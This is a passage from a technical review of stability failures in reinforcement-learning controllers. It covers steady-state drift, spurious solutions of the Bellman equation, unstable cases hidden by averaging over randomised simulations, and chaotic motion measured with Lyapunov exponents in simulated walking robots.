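A learned controller can also keep a robot near the goal throughout an episode but let it wander off later. Song and colleagues call this drift and saw it in their peg-touching task. They trained the controllers on episodes of 8 seconds, or 4,000 steps, about four times as long as the peg needs to reach any goal, and then tested them for 16 seconds.

Their explanation is that the closed loop has its equilibrium away from the goal. A neural network is flexible enough to bring the peg quickly to the goal and make it almost stop there, which earns a high return. Suppose the equilibrium is 0.5 from the goal and the peg, after reaching the goal, drifts towards the equilibrium by 2 per cent of the remaining distance each second. The peg is 0.07 from the goal after 8 seconds, 0.14 after 16 seconds and 0.45 after two minutes. The loop may well be stable in Lyapunov's sense, but about this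 equilibrium rather than the goal.

Song and colleagues attribute the drift to the finite horizon and say that longer training episodes would in theory remove it, but would take more time and money. They also trained with γ = 0.99 at 500 Hz, which discounts rewards heavily per second. This may have contributed to the drift, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

Their remedy comes from classical control. The policy receives the accumulated error as an extra input, alongside the current error e. *Model-free Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control using Matrix RLS* (2025) writes this quantity for a system that moves in steps as

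q(k+1) = q(k) + e(k).

At an equilibrium nothing changes, so q(k+1) = q(k), and that is possible only if e is zero.

The peg's sideways motion follows τ dx/dt = −x + u, with τ = 0.0437 seconds. Suppose the goal is x = 2 and the policy is u = 9e, where e = 2 − x is the error. The peg comes to rest at 1.8, where the error of 0.2 produces the action of 1.8 needed to hold it there. If the policy also responds to the accumulated error, the action keeps rising while the peg is short of the goal, so the peg can rest only at 2.

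For a neural policy, Song and colleagues prove that the goal is the only equilibrium under three conditions:

- Any two runs approach each other exponentially within a convex region.
- The policy receives both the current and the accumulated error.
- The action responds to the accumulated error in every direction, so that no persistent error can leave the action unchanged.

The extra input alone meets only the second condition. In the experiment, it raised the return from about −1,000 to about −100 for three sizes of network, but some test runs still drifted. The stability constraints ended the drift but raised the return only to about −70, a much smaller improvement than the extra input gave.

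Researchers have tried other ways to remove a lasting error. A quadratic penalty is very flat near zero (an error of 0.05 gives a penalty of only 0.0025 a step), so *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) adds an integral term to the reward. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, argue that reward design alone cannot solve the problem, because the error comes from approximate policies and limited training time. They give the policy network two outputs for each actuator, which receives the first output plus a running sum of the second.

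Adding a running sum of the network's second output reduced the lasting error by up to 52 per cent compared with a standard learned controller, in simulations of an electric drive and a grid-connected inverter. The sum is not guaranteed to remove the error completely, because it stops changing whenever the second output is zero, and training encourages but does not ensure that this happens only at zero error.

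Integral action learned in a simulator can also fail on the real machine. In flight tests of a small fixed-wing aircraft, *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) found a lasting error that did not appear consistently in simulation. The controller had learned to cancel disturbances in the simulator, but this did not transfer to flight. The team tried a pure integrator, separate integration with learned gains, shaped rewards and training with disturbances, but only eliminated the error by estimating it and adding the estimate to the commanded attitude. According to the paper, one reason to keep integral action out of the fast inner loop is that it reduces the phase margin, which measures how much extra lag the loop can take before it becomes unstable.

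### Several solutions of the Bellman equation

Many learning algorithms do not wait for complete runs to find out what a state is worth. They use the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of the next one:

V(x) = min over u of [ℓ(x, u) + γV(f(x, u))].

The lowest cost from x, written V(x), equals the cost of the best first step plus the discounted lowest cost from the state it leads to. A value-based algorithm represents V with a neural network and adjusts the weights until the two sides of this equation nearly agree at a sample of states. The remaining difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error. The policy then picks the action that minimizes the cost of the step plus the discounted value of V at the next state.

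The true value function satisfies this equation, and it is the only solution when there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1. Applying the right-hand side to two candidate functions reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its original size, so two different functions cannot both satisfy the equation. On an unbounded continuous state space the largest gap can be infinite, so this argument no longer rules out other solutions.

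For the doubling system with cost x² + u² and γ = 1, the Bellman equation has a second solution. Substituting V = Px² gives P² − 4P − 1 = 0, so P = 2 ± √5.

| P | Policy | Multiplier per step | x after 5 steps from x = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 + √5 = 4.236 | u = −1.618x | 0.382 | 0.008 |
| 2 − √5 = −0.236 | u = +0.618x | 2.618 | 123 |

The negative solution satisfies the equation exactly, but it cannot be a total cost, because no step costs less than zero. Its policy pushes x away from the target. From x = 1, the first step costs 1.382 and leads to a state with V = −1.618. The sum is −0.236, which equals V(1), as the equation requires.

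The equation compares only neighbouring steps. Applying it N times gives

V(x(0)) = (cost of the first N steps) + V(x(N)).

The last term goes to zero under the stabilising policy, so V is the total cost. Under the other policy, this term falls towards minus infinity exactly as fast as the accumulated cost rises.

Detectability helps only partly. The energy-saving cost u² has two nonnegative solutions, 0 and 3x², while the detectable cost x² + u² has only one. But the detectable cost also has a negative solution, which an ordinary neural network can represent because its outputs can be negative.

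#### How many solutions there are

You et al. study linear systems with n state variables and a quadratic cost. They build a 2n × 2n matrix from the dynamics and the cost weights. Under standard conditions, its eigenvalues come in pairs λ and 1/λ, with n inside the unit circle and n outside. They use n of the 2n eigenvectors to compute a matrix P that solves the Riccati equation. The eigenvalues for the chosen eigenvectors become those of the closed loop, so the loop is stable only if all n lie inside the circle. Only one choice of eigenvectors achieves that.

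For n state variables, there are (2n choose n) ways to choose, and You and colleagues conclude that the Bellman equation has at least that many solutions. That is 2 for one state variable, 6 for two and 924 for six. *Iterative and doubling algorithms for Riccati-type matrix equations* (2020), a review, also describes multiple solutions, one of which has all its eigenvalues inside the unit circle.

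The count is too high because not every choice of eigenvectors produces a P. *Quantum Solvers for Nonlinear Matrix Equations in Quantum Chemistry* (2026) explains that solutions of the continuous-time equation correspond one to one to subspaces of a particular form. For example, the separate systems dx/dt = x + u and dy/dt = 2y + v, with equal weights on everything, each have two solutions. Together they have four combinations, although there are six ways to choose two of the four eigenvectors.

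A value function xᵀPx needs a symmetric P, and a choice that includes both members of an eigenvalue pair generally doesn't give one. Taking one member from each pair leaves at most 2ⁿ quadratic solutions if the eigenvalues are all different, or 64 for six state variables. If eigenvalues repeat, there can be infinitely many. The number of unstable solutions can still grow exponentially with n, while only one solution is stabilising.

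#### What a network learns

You et al. tested whether a network would find the right solution, using two identical systems side by side, each following dx/dt = x + u, with all cost weights equal to 1. The stabilising value function is 2.414 times the squared distance from the origin. Another solution is −0.414 times the squared distance, and because the eigenvalues repeat, there is also a continuous ring of unstable solutions.

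A three-layer network with 128 neurons per layer was trained on 10,000 states from a square around the origin. After 1,000 passes through the data, the mean squared TD error was below 10⁻⁴, but the network had learned the negative solution, apart from an added constant, and its policy made the state diverge. A TD error near zero shows that the value function is consistent from one moment to the next, which can also be true of an unstable solution.

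You et al. argue that a network is more likely to find an unstable solution because there are so many. Their follow-up suggests the starting weights matter more. Two common ways of choosing small random weights tended to lead to the negative solution, and other ways led elsewhere. They suspect the negative solution is closer to the initial network.

Prescribing V at some states can also fail to separate the two solutions. If V must equal 2.414 on the unit circle, the negative solution fits as well once 2.828 is added to it, and without a discount, adding a constant to V changes neither the equation nor the policy. Requiring V to be zero at the origin doesn't separate the two solutions either, since both are zero there.

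#### A network that cannot go negative

You and colleagues instead build the network so that negative solutions are impossible:

V(x) = |h(x)|² + 0.001 |x − x*|².

Here h is a neural network whose output is zero at the target x* because its layers have no constant terms and its activation functions map zero to zero. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights.

If such a V solves the undiscounted equation, it decreases along every run at a rate equal to the running cost. V is then a Lyapunov function, and the policy is stabilising as long as the running cost is positive away from the target. This form also excludes the solution V = 0 of the energy-saving problem, without the detectability assumption needed before.

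They tried the design on a cart balancing a pole and on a drone flying in a vertical plane, with five random seeds for each. Both the new network and an ordinary one reached a low TD error. The ordinary network's controllers were unstable and had higher costs, while the new network's controllers were consistently stable. You and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one by Lutter and colleagues, which changes the discount during training and uses a different special network:

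| Task | Cost with the positive network | Cost with the earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear system | 0.87 | 4.38 |
| Cart and pole | 6.98 | 10.28 |
| Drone | 8.64 | 362.31 |

The theorem assumes that V solves the equation exactly at every state. The network's form guarantees that V is positive, but training only makes the error small at the sampled states, so V may not fall everywhere. The proof also assumes no discount.

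The design suits tasks that end at a fixed point. A walking robot has to settle into a limit cycle instead, and the positive form does not help there. For such tasks, You et al. suggest a better choice of starting weights or policy-based methods, which adjust the policy directly to improve its return. These methods don't require choosing between solutions of the Bellman equation, but they usually measure the return on episodes of limited length, so they can still miss slow divergence and drift.

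## Unstable cases hidden by averaging

The average return that policy-based methods maximise can stay high while the controller fails in a few of the cases that the average covers. Those cases can differ in more than their starting states. Engineers rarely know a machine's mass, friction or motor strength exactly, so they often train the controller in a simulator that draws new values for these properties in each episode. This method is called domain randomisation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) writes its objective as one average inside another:

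average over versions ξ of [ average over runs of version ξ of Σ γ^k r(x(k), u(k)) ],

where a version is one set of physical values and the sum ends with the episode.

Each version forms its own closed loop with the controller, so it has its own boundary between gains that stabilise it and gains that don't. Song and colleagues point out that this boundary depends only on the version's dynamics, whereas the average return also depends on how often each version occurs. If a version occurs a tenth as often, its failures count a tenth as much in the average, but its closed loop is no more stable.

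### One case in ten thousand

Suppose an actuator of strength b moves the state, and the policy is u = −Kx:

x(k+1) = x(k) − bKx(k) = (1 − bK) x(k).

The strength b is 1 in 9,999 of 10,000 cases and 2.1 in the remaining one. An episode starts at x = 1 and lasts five steps, with a penalty of x² at each step. The loop is stable if K lies between 0 and 2/b, so the upper limit is 2 in the common case and 0.952 in the rare one.

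With K = 1, x reaches zero in one step in the common version, and the cost is 1. In the rare version the multiplier is −1.1, so x changes sign and its magnitude grows by 10 per cent at every step. The cost is then 1 + 1.21 + 1.46 + 1.77 + 2.14 = 7.59, but the average cost rises only to 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 7.59, or about 1.0007.

| Gain K | Cost if b = 1 | Cost if b = 2.1 | Average cost | Stable in both? |
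| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 7.59 | 1.00066 | no |
| 0.997 | 1.00001 | 7.39 | 1.00065 | no |
| 0.952 | 1.0023 | 5.00 | 1.0027 | borderline |
| 0.9 | 1.0101 | 3.31 | 1.0103 | yes |

Every gain that stabilises both versions has an average cost above 1.0026. A gain of about 0.997 gives the lowest average cost, but it is unstable in the rare version. The optimal gain stabilises both versions only if the rare version makes up more than about one case in 440.

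Longer episodes would expose the problem. Over 17 steps or more, K = 0.9 has a lower average cost than K = 1, and over 50 steps the averages are 1.01 for K = 0.9 and 7.56 for K = 1. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that over endless, undiscounted runs, the average cost is infinite if the share of versions that the controller fails to stabilise is above zero. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) describes how each version's cost rises to infinity at its own stability boundary.

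Averaging therefore hides an unstable version only when something else keeps that version's cost finite. The five-step limit does this in the table, and a discount has the same effect. With endless runs and γ = 0.8, the gain K = 0.98 has an average cost of 1.0012 even though it is unstable in the rare case. Every gain that stabilises both versions has a higher average cost, above 1.0022. Training also uses a limited number of draws, so a rare version may be missing from the average.

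### The peg-touching experiment

Song and colleagues looked for such failures in their simulated peg task. The peg moves sideways and vertically, following its commands with time constants of 0.0437 and 0.01 seconds. Every run has a new target position, target force and slightly wavy surface, whose stiffness is between 1 and 31. The contact force is the stiffness times how far the peg presses into the surface. The penalty at each step is the size of the combined position and force error, plus a term for changing the action.

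A simplified controller shows how much the stability boundary varies between surfaces. Suppose the vertical command is s times the force error. At 500 updates a second, the step formula that Song and colleagues use multiplies any deviation from the resting height by

0.8 − 0.2 × s × stiffness.

The loop is stable if s times the stiffness is below 9, so s can be almost 9 on the softest surface but only 0.29 on the stiffest. On the softest surface, s = 0.29 would leave the peg's force 78 per cent below the target. Raising s improves the accuracy there but makes the loop unstable on the stiffest surfaces. The trained policies are nonlinear and also receive the accumulated error, so these limits are only a guide to their behaviour.

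Song and colleagues chose the PPO settings that worked best without stability constraints, including:

- three layers of 32 units with the tanh activation function
- a learning rate of 0.0001
- a clip range of 0.1, which limits how far one update can usefully shift the policy

Five random seeds gave similar results.

The tests, each of 8,000 runs, took place every 1,000 episodes from episode 4,000 to episode 9,000. A run counted as a failure if its average error over the last five steps exceeded 0.4. The policy was stable at episode 4,000, and the number of failures peaked at episode 9,000, at fewer than 40 of the 8,000 runs. Most of the failing runs oscillated, a fair number drifted, and a few stayed at a large error.

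The share of failing runs depends on the cut-off. With a limit of 0.2 instead of 0.4, it was 0.06 per cent at episode 5,000, 0.14 per cent at 6,000 and 0.85 per cent at 9,000. The paper gives the share for the 0.4 limit at episode 5,000 as "around 0.01%, that is, 8 trajectories", but 8 runs out of 8,000 are 0.1 per cent. At least as many runs should fail the stricter 0.2 limit, but 0.06 per cent is only about five runs. A single failing run at the 0.4 limit would fit both the 0.01 and the 0.06 per cent.

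The failures probably account for little of the difference in return between ordinary PPO (about −100) and the version with stability constraints (about −70). An error of 0.4 throughout the 4,000 training steps of a run would lower its return by about 1,600. If half a per cent of runs were like that, the average return would fall by only about 8.

The experiment shows that PPO converged to a local optimum, a policy that small changes do not improve, with unstable cases that barely affected the return. It doesn't show that the highest possible return required instability, because the constrained controller was stable and scored higher. The two-system example is a stronger case because the gain with the best average is unstable.

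### The contraction condition

The constraint comes from contraction theory, which compares runs with one another. A closed loop is contracting if the distance between any two runs at time t is at most Ce^(−βt) times their starting distance, for some positive C and β. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) explains that all runs then converge to a single run, whatever their starting states. Unlike a Lyapunov function, which measures progress towards a known equilibrium, run or set of states, contraction needs no target in advance. This suits the peg, whose resting position changes with the goal and the surface.

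To derive the condition, take two almost identical runs and call the small difference between them δx. If the system follows dx/dt = f(x, u), the difference changes at the rate

d(δx)/dt = (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂x) δx.

The first term is the system's own effect on the difference. The second is the controller's effect, since it responds to slightly different states with slightly different actions. The condition depends on the controller only through its slope ∂π/∂x, so it limits how strongly the action may respond to the state. For dx/dt = −x + u, the slope must be below 1, as before.

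With several state variables, two runs can move apart in one variable while approaching each other in another. The theory therefore uses a weighted squared distance between them, δxᵀMδx, where M is a positive definite matrix that may vary with the state and time. The loop is contracting if, for some M and positive α, this squared distance shrinks at a rate of at least 2α everywhere.

Finding a suitable M for a neural controller is difficult. The companion paper, *Stable Modular Control via Contraction Theory for Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Slotine and Pham, 2023), changes the coordinates so that the system splits into a hierarchy of simpler parts, each with its own network. The condition then becomes two inequalities per network, one for its response to the current error and one for its response to the accumulated error. If the system is already stable without the learned controller, only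 the signs of these responses matter. In a tanh network, a designer can set these signs by restricting the signs of the weights, without changing the learning algorithm.

The method needs a model of the dynamics, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the imposed structure may reduce performance somewhat. The inequalities are sufficient for stability but not necessary, so they can rule out stable controllers. They also assume continuous control, so they omit the extra limit that comes from updating in steps, which was 9 in the peg calculation.

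### Shifted parameters and larger networks

Song and colleagues also ran 8,000 trials of the controllers from episode 5,000 on tasks that differed from those used in training. They shifted the time constants and the surface profile by up to 50 per cent and the stiffness by up to 100 per cent. Most of the ordinary PPO runs missed the required accuracy, with errors of up to about 2.5 in force and 0.25 in position. The constrained controller stayed about as accurate as before. Its largest reported errors were around 0.14 in force and 0.008 in position, in eight runs (which the paper again gives as 0.01 per cent).

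Instability may be one reason for the difference. In the simplified force controller, halving the vertical time constant and doubling the stiffness to 62 lowers the highest stable value of s from 0.29 to about 0.065. But a run can also miss the required accuracy because its controller is slow or settles off target, and the final errors are not enough to distinguish these causes from instability. The constrained controller also benefited from a dynamics model, although that model did not include the shifts.

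In another test, they doubled the width of the policy and critic layers in stages from 32 to 512 units. With 256 units, ordinary PPO reached a return of about −100 and then collapsed at episode 2,000, while the constrained version could still learn. Shrinking the critic to 32 units rescued the constrained version with a 512-unit policy but did not rescue ordinary PPO.

Song and colleagues take this as a sign that large networks overfit to the small share of unstable cases. But the constraint also narrows the range of functions a large network can represent, which could prevent the collapse by itself.

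The evidence comes from a single simulated task with simple dynamics. Song and colleagues identified the failures by their final errors, so some failing runs may not have crossed their version's stability boundary. They leave open how often the effect occurs in other applications of reinforcement learning.

### The case for randomised training

The alternative to randomised training is often to design a controller for a single estimated model, which can fail even when the estimate is close. In an example from Fujinami and colleagues, the state grows by 5 per cent a step without control, the estimated growth is 1 per cent, and the objective penalises actions heavily. The optimal controller for the estimated model is u = −0.0424x, and with it the real state still grows by about 0.8 per cent a step.

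They also compared design methods on a simulated system with three state variables, fitting models to different amounts of data. Domain randomisation and robust control, which designs for the worst case in a range of models, both stabilised the system with less data than the single-model design. As the amount of data grew, domain randomisation improved faster than robust control and eventually matched the single-model design's rate of improvement.

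A second paper, *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports a test on a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. The pendulum's estimated mass was about twice the true value, and its estimated length about one and a half times the true value. A trial was a full success if the pendulum stayed upright for ten seconds and the arm stayed within 90 degrees of its centre. The controller trained on a range of masses and lengths had nine full successes in ten trials. The single-model controller had none. It kept the pendulum upright in nine trials, but the arm moved more than 90 degrees from its centre.

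These results show a clear benefit when the estimates are poor, but they show little about rare failures. Ten trials are too few to measure a failure rate of one in a thousand. The simulated comparison used 500 random seeds, but its plot shows the median and middle half of the results, which would look much the same if one seed in a hundred failed badly.

Direct measurements of rare instability in controllers trained this way are scarce. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example of a related failure, a broken safety limit rather than an unstable loop. The trained policy breaks the limit on the real system even when every simulated version is arbitrarily close to that system. The paper attributes this partly to averaging the constraint and partly to the mismatch between simulation and reality.

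Some methods require stability in every sampled version. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, start from a gain that stabilises all of them and keep each update small enough to maintain stability in every version. They prove that such an update always exists for a finite sample. But the starting gain may not exist. If b could be 1 or −1 in the two-system example, no gain would stabilise both versions. When one exists, Fujinami and colleagues find it by applying discount annealing to all the sampled versions at once.

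Their proof, like that of Nguyen-Le and Matni, requires the versions to be almost identical. Nguyen-Le and Matni's proof allows the system matrices to differ by at most 0.00002, even in the most favourable case. In Fujinami and colleagues' experiments, larger differences caused no trouble as long as some gain stabilised every version. But a controller that stabilises every sampled version may not stabilise a rare version that the sample missed. Nguyen-Le and Matni draw new versions at every update, which gives rare ones more chances to appear. With the same computing budget, they obtained better controllers than with a fixed sample.

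The gradient method in the sample-efficiency paper by Fujinami and colleagues leaves a version out of an update if the current controller fails to stabilise it, because that version's gradient would be infinite. The method worked in their experiments, but they have no proof that it converges. In the two-system example, the method would stay at K = 1 because it would skip the rare version, and the common version already has its lowest cost there.

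A designer can also replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to high costs. Fujinami and colleagues test the entropic risk,

(1/t) log E[exp(tJ)],

where J is the cost in each version. It approaches the average as t goes to zero and the worst case as t grows. For the five-step example with t = 1, the gain K = 1 scores 1.070 and K = 0.9 scores 1.011, so the stable gain now has the lower cost. The best gain under this measure is also stable in both versions. If the rare version were a thousand times rarer, the best gain at t = 1 would again be unstable in it, so the designer has to choose t with some idea of how rare the dangerous cases are.

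## Chaotic motion and small stability margins in high-scoring controllers

Unstable cases were rare in the peg task, but some controllers are unstable in nearly every run. They still score close to the maximum because they keep the system in states that earn high rewards. Simulated walking robots are the main example. Two almost identical starts soon lead to different motions, yet the robot keeps walking. Other high-scoring controllers are stable, but a slightly stronger motor or a short delay would make them unstable.

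### Lyapunov exponents

The maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ₁, measures how fast two almost identical runs separate. If they start a tiny distance δ apart, they are roughly δe^(λ₁t) apart after t steps. In a loop with one state variable and multiplier m, the exponent is ln |m|. The optimal loop for the doubling system therefore has an exponent of −0.96 at γ = 1, where runs converge, and +0.077 at γ = 0.3, where they separate.

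A system with n state variables has n exponents, one for each of n directions in state space. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them with a standard method:

1. Choose a starting state and make one displaced copy of it for each state variable, at a distance of 10⁻⁴.
2. Run the closed loop from the original and from every copy for 10 steps.
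3. Set the displacements at right angles to each other again, record the logarithm of how much each has grown or shrunk, and scale them all back to 10⁻⁴.
4. Repeat until the run reaches 1,000 steps, then divide each sum of logarithms by the number of steps.

The rescaling keeps the displacements small. The knee angles of two walking robots can differ by only a limited amount, so without rescaling the distance would stop growing and the estimate would be too low.

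The displacements must be kept at right angles because each would otherwise turn towards the direction of fastest growth. Suppose a loop multiplies one state variable by 1.1 at each step and the other by 0.5. After 10 steps, a displacement of (1, 1) has become (2.59, 0.001), which points almost entirely along the first variable. Two displacements left to turn freely would therefore both give an exponent of ln 1.1 = 0.095. Keeping the second at right angles to the first gives the other exponent, ln 0.5 = −0.693.

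The sum of the exponents shows whether a small cloud of starting states gains or loses volume. In this example the sum is −0.598, so the cloud's area shrinks by 45 per cent a step even though the cloud keeps getting longer. Young and Pugeault classify motion by two signs:

| Largest exponent | Sum of exponents | Motion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| negative | negative | stable: nearby runs converge |
| positive | negative | chaotic: nearby runs separate but stay in a limited region |
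| positive | positive | unstable: nearby runs separate and the cloud expands |

The signs in the middle row indicate chaos only if the runs also stay bounded. In the two-variable loop above, the largest exponent is positive and the sum of the exponents is negative, but the loop is not chaotic because its first variable grows to infinity. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, likewise note that a system with an unstable equilibrium can have a positive exponent without being chaotic.

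### Measurements on seven simulated tasks

Young and Pugeault were, as far as they know, the first to measure these exponents for trained neural controllers. They used seven simulated benchmark tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. Each step earns a reward of at most 1 and each episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the maximum return is 1,000.

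They trained three algorithms on every task, with three random seeds each. SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) learn from stored experience without a model of the system. Dreamer V3 learns a model and trains its policy on runs the model predicts. All three scored far above a controller that does nothing.

On the point mass and the two cart-pole tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative largest Lyapunov exponents. On the four walker and cheetah tasks, the largest exponent was positive for all three algorithms, and the exponents summed to a negative number. Dreamer V3's largest exponent was positive on all seven tasks. The do-nothing controller had an exponent of zero on every task, so the learned controllers had created the sensitivity.

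Dreamer V3 has an exponent of 0.161 on the walking task, so a difference of 10⁻⁴ grows to 1 in about 57 steps. When testing SAC on the same task, Young and Pugeault changed only the walker's starting torso angle, by 0.0005 degrees. The runs differed clearly after 50 steps, and their total rewards varied considerably.

They also calculated an exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was positive on the walker and cheetah tasks but negative on the point mass and cart-pole tasks, even for Dreamer V3. On those simpler tasks, the states of two Dreamer V3 runs separate while their rewards converge, so an evaluator who records only rewards cannot detect the chaos.

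### Why the return can stay high

Chaotic runs can be individually unpredictable and still have predictable averages. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, illustrate this with the logistic map, s(k+1) = m s(k)(1 − s(k)). At m = 4 its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, so a difference of one millionth between two starting values grows to order 1 in about 20 steps. But from almost every starting value between 0 and 1, the run stays in that range and has a long-term average of 0.5.

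The return sums the rewards over many steps, so it behaves like the average reward per step. If a chaotic walker is upright and moving forward in every posture it passes through, every run scores well, whatever order the postures come in.

Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, attribute the chaos partly to rewards that cover only part of the state. The reward for a walking humanoid depends on the height, angle and speed of its torso and leaves the other state variables free. This resembles the failure of detectability, except that the free variables vary within limits instead of growing without bound.

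Stability depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. On the cart-pole tasks, Dreamer V3 was chaotic, while SAC and TD3 had the same rewards and were stable.

### Training for smaller exponents

In their 2024 paper, Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos by changing Dreamer V3's training objective. Its learned model is random, so it can predict several futures from the same state. They had it predict three and penalised the policy for the variance between them. This gave the following averages:

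| Task | Return, standard | Return, with penalty | Exponent, standard | Exponent, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point mass | 869.5 | 880.5 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Cart-pole balance | 978.6 | 970.5 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 781.4 | 866.4 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Walker stand | 973.0 | 961.6 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walker walk | 948.6 | 950.7 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Walker run | 646.3 | 698.4 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
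| Cheetah run | 737.7 | 675.2 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

The exponent fell on six tasks, becoming negative on only one, and rose on cart-pole swing-up. Young and Pugeault also added random noise to the controllers' observations on every task except the point mass. With this noise, the penalised controllers scored better than standard Dreamer V3 on four of the six tasks and about the same on walker stand and cheetah run. Reductions in the exponent did not closely correspond to gains in noise resistance. Swing-up became more resistant although its exponent rose, while walker stand had the largest fall in exponent of these six tasks but gained little resistance.

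The method in their 2026 paper, GIFT, works with any learning algorithm. It starts from a trained policy, runs it from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each, and keeps the run with the highest return as a reference. It then drops the original reward and continues training with a new one. At each step, the method finds the point of the reference run closest to the current observation and takes the next point of that run as the target. If the robot's next observation is at distance d from the target, the reward is

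1 / (1 + 5.67d²).

The reward is 1 for an exact match and falls to one half at a distance of 0.42. Because d includes every observed variable, the policy can no longer ignore the ones that the original reward left free. Young and Pugeault report these results for SAC, again with three seeds:

| Task | Return before | Return after | Exponent before | Exponent after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
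| Walker walk | 975.7 | 974.4 | 0.0661 | 0.0047 |
| Walker run | 758.8 | 735.1 | 0.0841 | 0.0106 |
| Humanoid stand | 937.1 | 961.7 | 0.0654 | 0.0057 |
| Humanoid walk | 919.6 | 939.7 | 0.1918 | 0.0034 |
| Humanoid run | 282.1 | 345.5 | 0.2058 | 0.0040 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that return and sensitivity can vary independently. The returns differ by 1.3 points out of 1,000, which is within their confidence intervals, but the exponents differ by a factor of 14. A difference of 10⁻⁴ grows to 1 in about 140 steps before the extra training, but would take about 1,960 steps afterwards, almost twice the length of an episode.

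GIFT didn't work as well with PPO. On the walking task, PPO's exponent rose from 0.0455 to 0.0526, with overlapping confidence intervals, and its return fell from 960.5 to 903.8. A small exponent also doesn't show that a controller is good. Before GIFT, the humanoids trained with PPO scored between 12 and 84 points with exponents of only about 0.01, presumably because a robot that has fallen over moves little and hardly reacts to small changes.

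### Stable gaits

A walking robot needs an attracting limit cycle rather than an equilibrium. If its gait is stable, the robot returns to the same stride after a small push.

The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ₁, of a stable periodic gait is zero. If one of two identical walkers starts a twentieth of a stride ahead, it stays that far ahead, so a displacement along the cycle neither grows nor shrinks and has an exponent of zero. All the other exponents are negative. Requiring λ₁ to be negative would therefore reject stable gaits, but a clearly positive λ₁ still rules out a stable gait.

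Stability can also be checked stride by stride, by recording the robot's state each time its left foot lands. In a steady gait the recorded state is always the same, and the gait is stable if small deviations from it die out over successive strides. If a stride takes 30 control steps, a small deviation grows about sevenfold per stride at SAC's original exponent of 0.066, and by about 15 per cent at 0.0047. With runs of only 1,000 steps, it is hard to tell whether an exponent as small as 0.0047 is above zero. GIFT's reward is also compatible with a stable gait, because it compares the robot with the nearest point of the reference run and doesn't penalise being ahead or behind in time.

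The walker's standing task requires no repeating motion, but all three algorithms produced chaotic motion on it, so the need for a gait does not explain all the chaos in these experiments. Dreamer V3 had its highest exponent on this task, 0.169, with a return of 973.

Chaos doesn't have to make a robot fall, either. The irregular motion can stay within upright postures, which may be good enough for a robot that only has to travel. SAC's walker had an interquartile mean of 975.7 points, so it can't have spent much time on the floor in typical runs. But this mean leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs, so it could miss a substantial number of falls. The SAC humanoid, however, often fell, and Young and Pugeault attribute this to its unstable motion.

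Training can also produce attracting cycles. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied policies with an internal memory, which they trained on mazes and simple video games. A policy repeated the same task over many episodes, and its memory carried over each time the maze or game was reset. Once the policy had adapted, its memory traced a closed loop, which soon recovered after a disturbance to the memory or the game.

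Li and colleagues ran pairs of almost identical executions for 1,000 steps. The exponents were mostly negative for trained policies and positive for networks with random weights, across several network types and two training methods. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to chaos, but unlike walking, these tasks include resets. Each reset returns the maze or game to its starting state and gives the memory a regular rhythm to follow. A walking robot isn't reset between strides, so its controller has to correct deviations itself.

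In a balancing task, a limit cycle is a fault. Zhang and Capel (2020), in *LEOC*, used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the algorithm that TD3 improves on, to train a pendulum controller. Its average error was 1.8 degrees, and they note that such a policy can oscillate around upright, which makes upright unstable in Lyapunov's sense. Yet when they varied the masses and gravity in a later test, they used the return as a proxy for stability, assuming that an unstable system would score worse.

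### Fractal return surfaces

Chaos also affects how the return depends on the policy. Wang and colleagues show that the return may have no gradient if

λ₁ > −ln γ,

which means that runs separate faster than the discount shrinks their rewards. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.01005.

The argument follows two runs that start a tiny distance δ apart:

1. The distance grows like δe^(λ₁t) and reaches order 1 after about T = ln(1/δ)/λ₁ steps.
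2. From then on the runs are unrelated, so their rewards can differ by a fixed amount at every step.
3. The discount has shrunk those rewards by γ^T, which equals δ^α with α = −ln γ/λ₁.

The two returns can therefore differ by an amount proportional to δ^α. The steps before T add a difference of the same order. A small change in the policy's parameters separates the runs in the same way, so the result also applies to two nearly identical policies that start from the same state.

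If α is at least 1, halving δ at least halves the difference in return. If α is below 1, the difference shrinks more slowly than δ, so the slope between the two points grows without limit as they get closer. A return surface like this can be fractal, with new bumps at every magnification.

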